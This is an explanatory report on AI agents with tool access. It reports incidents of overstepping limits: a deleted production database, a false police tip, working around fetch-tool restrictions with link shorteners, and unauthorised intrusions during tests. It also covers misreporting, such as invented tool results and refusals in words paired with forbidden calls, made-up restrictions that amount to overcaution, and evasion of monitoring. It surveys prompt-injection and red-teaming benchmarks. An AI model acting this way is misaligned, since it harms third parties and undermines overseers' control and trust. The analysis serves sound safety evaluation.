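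The evidence for the story is thin. It rests largely on Andrew's account and screenshots, and many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. Reports also differ on how far ahead the assistant booked. It was several weeks in Schneier's extract, but months in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

### Forms, fees and short links

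Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports similar behaviour in four groups of cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Most of these cases are overreach. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

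In the most publicised case, Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 live access to the web and told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. On 18 July the model filled it in with an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip broke no rule that Anthropic had written down, although any employee would have known not to send it. That makes it harder to classify than another case that Fortune also mentions, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that point.

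The site had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The Philadelphia police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic judges that all the cases in the report had minimal real-world effects. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

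### Counting the runs where nothing happened

These incidents show that each kind of failure can happen with ordinary tools and recent models, and which safeguards failed or, in one case at PocketOS, worked. We can't estimate from them how often an agent with the same access would do harm, because nobody counted the harmless runs. A deletion like PocketOS's could happen once in a thousand such jobs or once in a hundred million.

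Some incidents are also more likely to be reported than others. A newspaper will report an agent that wipes a company's database but ignore one that mislabels an invoice. Firms may say nothing about an embarrassing loss, whereas Crane and Railway both had reasons to speak publicly, since Crane wanted other Railway customers to know what had happened and Railway wanted to keep those customers. Harm that is hard to notice is the most likely to go unreported, because someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can report it. The police, for example, had the false tip in their records for nearly three months without knowing what it was.

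Even when a company counts incidents, the rate depends heavily on which model runs it includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet during such a test, a rate of one in 47,000. After a fourth came to light, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which works out at one in 120 million. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower, mostly because the second search included a huge number of runs that gave the model little chance to break into anything.

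A count from one narrow test can mislead when applied to other uses. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. But the institute had asked the model to hack, so a mail-order firm cannot use this range to estimate how often a support assistant will overreach when it handles damaged orders.

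### When an action counts as reversible

An action is reversible if someone can, with acceptable effort and expense, return what it changed to its former state, or to one that the people affected accept as just as good. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on who would undo it and how soon they would have to act. Andrew's assistant could not put the other customer back on the waiting list, but the gym's staff may well have been able to until the class took place.

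A refund sent to the wrong person is reversible for the customer but often not for the firm. Because money is interchangeable, the firm can still pay £38 to the customer who should have had it, which corrects the mistake for her. The payment company may be able to cancel the wrong payment while it is pending. After it arrives, the firm depends on the stranger's goodwill or on a legal claim that costs more than the refund. If the firm can't recover the money, it loses no more than the £38, which may be too little for it to care about.

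A sent email is harder to undo, because nobody can make a reader forget it. Some mail systems let a sender recall a message, but usually only inside one organisation or before the recipient has opened it. The firm can send a correction, but how much that repairs depends on what the email said. A correction fully fixes a wrong delivery date but does much less for a message that accuses a customer of fraud.

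A deleted database row is often the easiest case if there is a backup, but the backup restores the row as it was when the firm made the copy. If the copy is from midnight and the deletion happened at four in the afternoon, sixteen hours of changes are missing. Other systems have also changed since the copy was made. After Crane restored the old backup, his newest customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

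How much of a leak can be undone depends partly on whether the leaked information can be replaced. If the assistant emails a stranger the firm's payment key, the firm can cancel the key and issue a new one, though this doesn't undo anything the stranger has already done with it. The firm cannot issue a customer a new home address. The label "read tool" therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Looking something up changes nothing, but it can lead to a disclosure that may be permanent.

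How much an undo is worth can be put in a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the probability that someone notices in time, *r* the cost of reversing it, and *L* the loss if nobody does. The expected loss per action is then

*p* [ *d* *r* + (1 − *d*) *L* ].

Suppose that 2% of refunds are wrong, that each wrong refund loses £38, and that cancelling a pending one costs £4 of staff time. At 500 refunds a day, the firm loses £380 a day if nobody notices the mistakes, £210 if staff catch half of them in time, and £74 if they catch nine in ten. The three cases differ only in *d*, the share caught in time, which depends on how long a refund can be cancelled and on whether anyone is checking. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a two-day window for undoing the action would have been enough for him. It would not have helped with the false police tip,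 which went unnoticed for 81 days.

### Dry runs and delays

Some methods act before a change takes effect. In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. The refund tool might return "would pay £38.00 to the card used for order 48231, one kettle", and a person or program checking that output could notice the kettle. Railway's dashboard has a similar feature called staged changes, which collects proposed modifications and shows the differences, but applies nothing until someone deploys them. A dry run could also have answered Andrew's question by showing whether the system would accept the cancellation, while leaving the other customer in place.

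Many services don't offer a dry run, though. Where one exists, its report may be out of date a minute later. If another employee refunds the teapot between the preview and the payment, the customer gets two refunds. A preview may also leave out an important fact. If a preview of the PocketOS deletion had given only the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits, it would not have shown that the disk belonged to production.

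Delayed sending lets the agent finish its work but postpones the effect. The harness could keep each email in an outbox for ten minutes and send it unless somebody cancels. The same works for refunds if the firm pays them in one batch at the end of the day. Unlike an approval gate, which holds an action until someone allows it, a delay lets the action through by default, so it takes little attention, but it offers no protection unless a person or program checks the outbox. A delay suits an apology better than an urgent message, such as a warning that a product is dangerous.

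A delay can also mislead the agent. If the sending tool returns "sent" while the message is still in the outbox, and an employee then cancels it, the agent continues as if the customer had been told. The tool should return "queued", and the harness should add a note to the record if someone cancels the message.

### Soft deletion

Soft deletion hides or marks an item and destroys it only later. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes this process for volumes. The software stamps the volume's record with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If the deletion is cancelled in that time, the software clears the stamp and restores the volume. Otherwise, a second process detaches the volume from running services, has the machine that holds it destroy the data, and cleans up the records. If something fails, the software resets the volume's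 status and reports the error.

The published code also shows two ways such a scheme can fail. The function that begins a deletion has an option for the delay, and if the caller omits it, or certain details about the user are missing, the software deletes the volume immediately. In the simplified version of the waiting step that Abdelwahab prints, any signal that changes the planned action ends the wait, and everything except a cancellation leads straight to permanent deletion. An agent whose credential allowed it to send such a signal could therefore cut the 48 hours short.

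In April, Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older API that PocketOS's agent called did not, and it carried out the deletion immediately. People mostly used the dashboard, and programs used the API. Railway has since applied the delay to every deletion through the API and to the backups. A firm that connects an agent should check whether actions can be undone on the route the agent will use, which may not be the one its staff know.

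Even when soft deletion works, the firm pays to store the deleted data, and a customer who wants her data erased has to wait. Soft deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent set every price in a catalogue to zero, the firm would need to have kept earlier versions of each record to restore the prices.

### Compensating actions

When a change has taken effect and no undo exists, the firm can take a second action that offsets the first. For example, it can pay the right customer after refunding the wrong one, or send a correction after a false statement. Engineers can prepare by pairing each write tool with a compensating tool and having the harness log every completed call. If a run goes wrong at the fifth step, the harness uses the log to offset the completed steps in reverse order.

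A compensating action can go wrong in the same ways as any other action. If the harness sends a payment and receives no reply, it cannot determine whether the money moved, and a retry might pay twice. The usual precaution is to give each payment a unique number and reuse it for any retry, so that the payment company ignores a second request with the same number. An assistant may also be able to take an action but not reverse it. Andrew's assistant could remove a stranger from the waiting list because the gym's API did not check authorisation for cancellations, but it could not add the stranger back.

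Leaving the repair to the agent that caused the damage is risky. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes matters worse. It is safer to use fixed code for routine repairs and a person for unusual ones. Neither helps once someone outside the firm has relied on the original action. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that her replacement teapot will arrive before a wedding, and she cancels her order with another shop, correcting the mistake quickly does not restore that order.

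### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete or alter it. Keeping a copy in another country does not help if the same token can erase both the copy and the original. Requiring a separate credential that never appears in the agent's files may protect a copy even in the same building. PocketOS had one set of backups inside the volume that the agent deleted, but Railway had another set at a different site, which appears to have saved the data.

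To separate credentials, the firm can give the backup program its own key, which lets it read the order database and add copies to a store. The assistant's harness has no key to that store. The store does not let even the backup program delete or change a copy for, say, thirty days. An agent that found every token on the firm's machines could then destroy the live database but not last night's copy. The arrangement fails if someone leaves an administrator's key to the store in a project folder, which is roughly how the PocketOS agent got its token.

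The time between backups determines how much data the firm can lose. With one backup a night and 500 complaints a day, a deletion just before midnight loses nearly 500 complaints. Slow damage is worse. If the assistant has been writing wrong addresses into the database for six weeks and backups are kept for thirty days, every remaining backup contains some of the errors. Restoring an older backup from elsewhere would remove the errors, but also six weeks of good orders.

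A firm also has to know that its backups exist and work. For about three days Crane believed that his recent data might be lost for good, and more than thirty hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. A firm can shorten such a wait by restoring a copy onto a spare machine every few months, checking that the orders are there, and noting how long it took.

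Backups can't undo a disclosure, because the firm still has its data and the harm is that someone else has it too. They also slightly increase the risk of disclosure. Each copy of the order database contains every customer's address, so a firm that keeps thirty copies in case a careless agent damages the original has thirty more files that could be stolen.

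## Whether safe answers in conversation predict safe use of tools

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out once it has tools. Before the mail-order firm gives its assistant the refund key, it could cheaply test the model by typing in a few hundred requests that the assistant should turn down, such as refunds on other people's orders, and counting the refusals. Researchers have tested chatbots this way for years, so the firm may even find published scores for its model. Several groups of researchers tested in 2026 whether models that refuse requests in chat also refrain from carrying them out with tools. Refusals in chat gave some information about this, but models behaved differently with tools too often for a firm to depend on chat scores.

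### Refusals, attempts and completed actions

Suppose a warehouse temp asks the assistant to refund his sister's order, which the assistant is not allowed to do. A refusal in text is a reply that declines the request. An attempted action is a forbidden tool call that the model produces, whether or not it takes effect. A completed action is one that does take effect, which here means money leaves the firm's account.

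An attempted tool call may never be completed, because the harness can block it or the payment company can reject it. A written refusal is separate from both the attempt and its completion. One output can contain a polite refusal and a refund call, and a simple harness will execute the call anyway. The model may also make the call first and decline in its final message, so anyone who reads only that message will count the run as safe.

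A model can even invent a refusal, telling the user that a request was not allowed when it had called the tool and got nothing useful back. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, asked four models ordinary business questions and made their tools return empty or damaged data without an error message. In one of 396 usable runs, a model explained the missing data by citing a restriction that nobody had set. After Singh added a standard instruction to protect privacy, this happened in 15 of 380 runs.

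### A simulated bank

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums to get round it. They gave the same requests to two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in three set-ups: without tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden transfers through and recorded them, and with one that blocked them. There were 50 requests of each of five kinds, some plain and some with an added complication, which made 1,500 trials across the two models and three set-ups.

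The table gives the share of trials with tools in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous description of the transfer | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never wrote anything that broke the rules. In one example, the model without tools declined to transfer $2,000 because of the limit. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, and with the blocking tool, it tried to send the full $2,000 at once.

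The comparison is less clear-cut than these numbers make it seem. A model without tools cannot transfer money, so its rate of forbidden transfers had to be zero, and the researchers could only examine what it wrote. The abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but the results show text violation rates for Mistral of 2% for claims of authority and 18% each for arithmetic and emergencies. Its rate for emergencies with tools was also 18%. Both models were old by the time the paper came out in March 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

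For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report attempted violations in 82% of trials and completed violations in 41%. They warn that counting only completed violations hides much of the risk, and they are right, because that count omits every attempt the software blocked. But completed violations may be exactly half of attempts because of the study's design. The figures cover 100 trials, apparently 50 with blocking and 50 without, so if the model attempted violations equally often in both, blocking would stop half of them.

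### Refusing and calling in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often a model refuses in words and makes the forbidden call anyway. They tested six commercial-scale models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, as assistants in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Their measure for a run *x* is

GAP(*x*) = T-safe(*x*) ∧ ¬TC-safe(*x*),

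where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". TC-safe is true if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. T-safe is true if its final reply refuses and contains none of the personal data that the researchers had planted in the tools' results. When a forbidden call is followed by a reply that does contain such data, they count a leak instead.

Each field had seven scenarios that asked for something forbidden and two that were legitimate. The researchers combined these with three system prompts, two phrasings, three levels of enforcement and three repetitions, which gave 17,420 usable runs. Of the three system prompts, one was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely.

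Even with the safety instructions, every model had runs in which it refused but also made a forbidden call. This happened in 219 of the roughly 4,500 runs with forbidden requests, or just under 5%. A low GAP rate does not by itself show that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses scores zero. A more useful measure is the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call, compared with the model's overall rate of forbidden calls.

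When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 84% of all runs and in 79% of the runs where it refused in text (211 of 266), so its refusals were almost no help in predicting its actions. Under the same prompt, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26% and 7%, so a refusal was a fairly good sign that it made no forbidden calls. With the safety instructions, DeepSeek V3.2 fell in between, at 62% and 31%.

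Prompt wording also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety instructions but in only 16% when the prompt encouraged tool use. Claude had the smallest range, from 95% to 74%.

Claude's lead is partly due to how rarely it used tools, since it made no calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that all six models have similarly limited safety reasoning once they start using tools. That conclusion is too strong, because making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, and the calculation excludes those runs.

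In some runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. With the neutral prompt, this cut leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The test was very unlikely to show fewer attempts, because a model received no sign of the enforcement until the software denied a call, and that call had already marked the run as unsafe. The result shows that blocking works without any change in the models' behaviour, but not whether models would attempt fewer forbidden calls if they were told about the block beforehand.

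### Objections to the count

The tools in this experiment were mock-ups that returned all their data whatever the model asked for, whereas a real service might have refused the request or returned only the permitted part. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, although the tools' descriptions warned that the data was sensitive. On the legitimate requests, the checking rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14% of DeepSeek's. These errors could account for part of DeepSeek's bad results but not for the general pattern.

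Some of the 219 cases may also be exploratory calls, in which the model read the data, realised that it should not share it, and declined. The researchers doubt this for the 167 cases with only one forbidden call, because the model made the call and stopped. But exploration would also produce a single call followed by a refusal. How much this matters depends on the tool. A model that reads a customer's record without disclosing it has broken an access rule but may have done little damage. Issuing a refund cannot be exploratory, because it does more than read data.

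Most of the scenarios also used manipulative prompts, which an ordinary customer would seldom write. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models plainly unethical requests phrased as everyday office work, such as filtering job applicants by sex. Across 194,400 trials in five languages, the models made about 16,800 calls that could change something and had real content. In 8.57% of these cases, or about 0.7% of all trials, the model refused or objected on ethical grounds but also made a harmful call. These figures may be too high, because one of the researchers labelled 83 cases by hand and found that only two thirds of those the automatic judge had put in this category belonged there.

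With ordinary requests, then, models seem to contradict their words outright with their actions only occasionally. The system prompt made a bigger difference. Bonás and colleagues found harmful actions in 2.76% of trials when the prompt told the model to weigh the ethics of a request, and in 13.64% when it did not. For some models, the language of the request also mattered a lot. Even with the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully on 1.2% of requests in English and 40.2% in Hindi, so a test in English would have greatly understated the risk for a firm with Hindi-speaking users.

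### The same request with and without tools

GAP compares words and actions within one run, while a firm that relies on a chat test is making a prediction from one run to another. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this prediction directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in groups of three that express the same request as plain chat, with tools, and with tools under added pressure. For each of five open-weight models, they took the harmful requests that the model had refused in chat and counted how many led to a forbidden call when it had tools:

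divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

The next table shows this for tools without added pressure. The last column, calculated from the paper's other figures, gives the same rate for harmful requests the model had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call, after refusing in chat | Forbidden call, after not refusing in chat |
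|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

For every model, a refusal in chat made a forbidden call less likely, but by only 4 to 25 percentage points. The choice of model mattered more. Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, yet Qwen went on to make the forbidden call more than twice as often. Command-R's rate was low partly because it often doesn't call tools at all; it called one on only 40% of harmless requests. Safety instructions reduced divergence in all five models, to 3% in Gemma but only to 39% in Qwen.

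Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without executing them, so their figures count attempted calls. Their prompts with tools also explicitly mentioned the tools, so the presence of tools was not the only difference between the two versions. Llama's rate is also uncertain, because it attempted forbidden calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main experiment but 61% in the sample for a later one.

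Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, point out a related weakness in the simulated bank experiment. No trial showed the model its tools while asking it only to talk, so the experiment could not separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being expected to use it. They added this condition and tested eight open-weight models on a public set of harmful tasks. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models were instructed to act than in plain conversation. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from 94% to under 10%.

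An agent-style prompt without any tools made little difference. When the models could see the tools but were told to answer in prose, 23% to 62% of the full drop occurred, even after the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to make tool calls. A chat test without tools therefore misses the effect that seeing tools has on the model's behaviour before anyone asks it to act. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the researchers used an AI judge to recognise refusals in conversation but looked for specific tool calls in the other conditions.

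### What changes inside the model

One explanation is that a model with tools fails to notice that a request is harmful. Researchers can check this in open-weight models because they can read the activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They average the activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and obtain a direction:

*r* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

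How far a new request's activations lie along *r* gives a single number, a kind of internal harm signal.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that this signal still separated harmful from harmless requests when the models had tools. At the same signal strength, however, the models refused less often with tools than in conversation, and the difference was largest for the requests that registered as least harmful.

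Gupta and colleagues built their direction the same way but treated it as a refusal signal. This signal was weaker with tools present in four of their five models. A weak signal also predicted forbidden calls. If you randomly chose one run with a forbidden call and one without, the signal would be weaker in the run with the forbidden call 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shift activations about as much along randomly chosen directions as along the harm direction, so part of the drop may be a general effect of adding tools.

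Gupta and colleagues set the signal back to its level in chat to test whether its weakening causes the forbidden calls. This removed 13% to 34% of forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. The models mostly stopped calling tools rather than making safer calls, and 80% to 96% of their remaining calls were forbidden. Pushing the signal further suppressed legitimate work too. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all forbidden calls also removed about nine in ten harmless ones. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses, so it could help a monitor flag risky runs but is a poor way to control what the model does.

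### Whether refusal training carries over

Developers train models to refuse mainly by rewarding good text replies or having the models imitate them. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that training on text therefore only partly affects tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether it affects them at all.

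Researchers gave seven small open-weight models one tool, which fetches a web page, and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. In 33.6% of cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same output. They then trained each model further on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call.

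In three models, this text-only training cut calls on harmful requests by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool on at least 95% of harmless requests. Training on words can therefore change actions. But the three models still made some harmful calls, and the other four runs were inconclusive because two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one made about a fifth fewer calls on harmless requests. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same recipe, so nobody knows how reliable the gains are. The tool could only read pages, so the result may not hold for one that spends money.

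The same experiment shows why a firm can't replace text tests with counts of tool calls. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but in 64.5% of the runs where it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from its training data.

### What a test on text alone licenses

A text test can help a firm compare models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ranked 19 models on a text test of resistance to manipulative prompts and on a test of harmful tasks with tools. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The tool test also counts a model as safe if it tries to do harm and fails.

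Rodríguez and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusal in conversation poorly predicted which of their eight models would refuse with tools. This may be because the text test was too easy to separate the models, as seven of the eight refused about 90% or more of requests in conversation. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used only one style of manipulative prompt. Half the models refused everything, and the correlation was 0.50 instead of 0.72.

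A firm still can't tell from a good ranking how often the best model will make a forbidden call. One test of actions also can't replace all the others. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared how four safety tests for agents ranked twelve models and found almost no agreement (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1).

A high refusal rate in chat is therefore evidence that the model will refuse similar requests in chat, in the same language and under the same prompt. If the test was hard enough to separate the models, the mail-order firm can also reasonably use it to draw up a shortlist. But to estimate how often the assistant will make wrongful refunds, the firm has to test whole runs in a copy of its systems and count attempted and completed refunds separately in the harness's record. The firm also needs to check that record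 after launch, because if the assistant tells the warehouse temp that it can't refund his sister's order, only the harness's record and the payment company's can show whether it issued the refund.

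## What testing before access can show

Evaluation before access means testing the complete system, including the model, harness, tools, instructions and permission scope, while its tool calls cannot yet affect anyone. One way to do this is to run the assistant in a copy of the firm's systems.

A capability benchmark measures whether a model can do a certain kind of task. SWE-bench, for example, measures how many faults in real software a model can fix. Whoever runs the benchmark chooses the model's tools and instructions, so the score applies to that set-up, not to the mail-order firm's assistant. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer, because the skill it uses to work around a broken search page may also help it get around a refund limit.

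Monitoring after launch gives a better picture of real use than a test can, but it finds problems only after they have happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and a similar share contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents had already merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation.

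A test with real side effects, such as the hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, falls outside the definition. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It has since tightened its controls on that access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July. Testers therefore have to test the sandbox before the agent, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

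### The case for testing first

The argument for requiring such a test runs as follows:

1. An assistant with a live credential can cause losses that nobody can fully undo, and some of them fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Neither a benchmark score nor a chat test shows how often this assistant, with these tools, would cause such losses.
3. A trial with harmless copies of the tools can expose some of its faults before they cost anything.
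4. For a credential that can do serious damage, the trial costs less than the losses it is likely to prevent.
5. Therefore, whoever grants such a credential should run the trial first and withhold the credential if the results are bad.

The PocketOS deletion and the gym's waiting list support the claim about losses, and the experiments on refusals in chat support the claim about scores. The claims about what a trial can find and what is lost by waiting for one are easier to dispute. A trial may be too small to catch a rare fault, and a model that recognises the trial may behave differently afterwards. Waiting also delays the tool's benefits, and for a harmless tool that delay may do more harm than the tool could. Even so, the conclusion is only that a trial is necessary before a model gets dangerous credentials, not that a good result is enough to grant them.

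### Emulated tools and planted attacks

Testers can replace a tool with a second language model that makes up the tool's results. In ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 read each tool call from the agent under test and wrote a plausible reply, so nobody had to program a fake bank or mail server. The tests covered 36 sets of tools with 144 test cases, and human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures found could really have happened. An emulator is useful for finding out what an agent might try, but its replies are only guesses, so it is a poor guide to what a real payment company would do with the same request sent twice.

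AgentDojo, published in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests agents on working programs. The agent gets 97 everyday tasks and simulated accounts for email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The researchers hid malicious instructions in the data that the tools return, such as an email the agent has to summarise. Afterwards, ordinary code checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The tasks and attacks combine into 629 security cases.

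Fixed attacks go out of date, because developers can train models to resist them and attackers can write new ones. In January 2025, staff at the US AI Safety Institute reported new attacks on AgentDojo's tasks. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one. AgentDojo is now more useful as a template for designing new tests than as a source of scores. For example, the mail-order firm could insert its own fake head-office messages into copies of complaints and check whether the model calls the refund tool.

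Software can also write the attacks. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, describe a system from the security company Enkrypt AI that generates attacks from only a short description of the agent. It produced 120 hostile conversations for each of seven kinds of risk and ran them against two AI agents, a restaurant receptionist and a stock-advice assistant, testing each with four different models. Risk scores averaged 56% for governance, which covers agents that pursue the wrong objective, and reached 65% for privacy in the stock-advice assistant.

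Each score is an average share of violated criteria, not a measure of how often a restaurant's customers would run into trouble. If a scenario drew nothing worrying from a cautious GPT-4 agent, the researchers replaced it with a harder one. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it raises the scores. The base models also included small ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano.

### Replaying real conversations

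To estimate how often something will go wrong in use, testers need situations in the proportions in which they really occur. OpenAI took these from its own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
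2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real one.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions by which a language model labels each kind of misbehaviour, and count. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations and compare.

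The method estimates *r*(*X*), the rate at which a new model *X* misbehaves after release, using *r*(*X* → *Y*), the rate at which *X* misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with an old model *Y*. It simulates only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating several did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

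The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with an existing OpenAI test made of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had never recorded a failure and so could not register a change. All 13 cases concerned forbidden content such as harassment, because the older test covers nothing else. Across all the behaviours that changed this much, including misuse of tools, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

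Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Forecast and real rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), mostly separating common misbehaviour from rare. But the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall. The simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed roughly the same. The simulation therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will.

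The next table gives four of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts the model's reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

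The first row is a success, since the simulation predicted that false statements about tools would triple. The worst miss is the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

### Why the largest forecasts failed

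An error like this could come from the test environment or from the old conversations, which may differ from those users have with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations recorded with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then match real use, so any large difference from the real rate must come from the environment. They also compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 wrote when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of using old conversations.

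The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since corrected this. Simulating tools is a more lasting problem, because what a tool returns depends on the state of a website, file or account at that moment, and a recorded conversation contains only the results of the calls the old model made.

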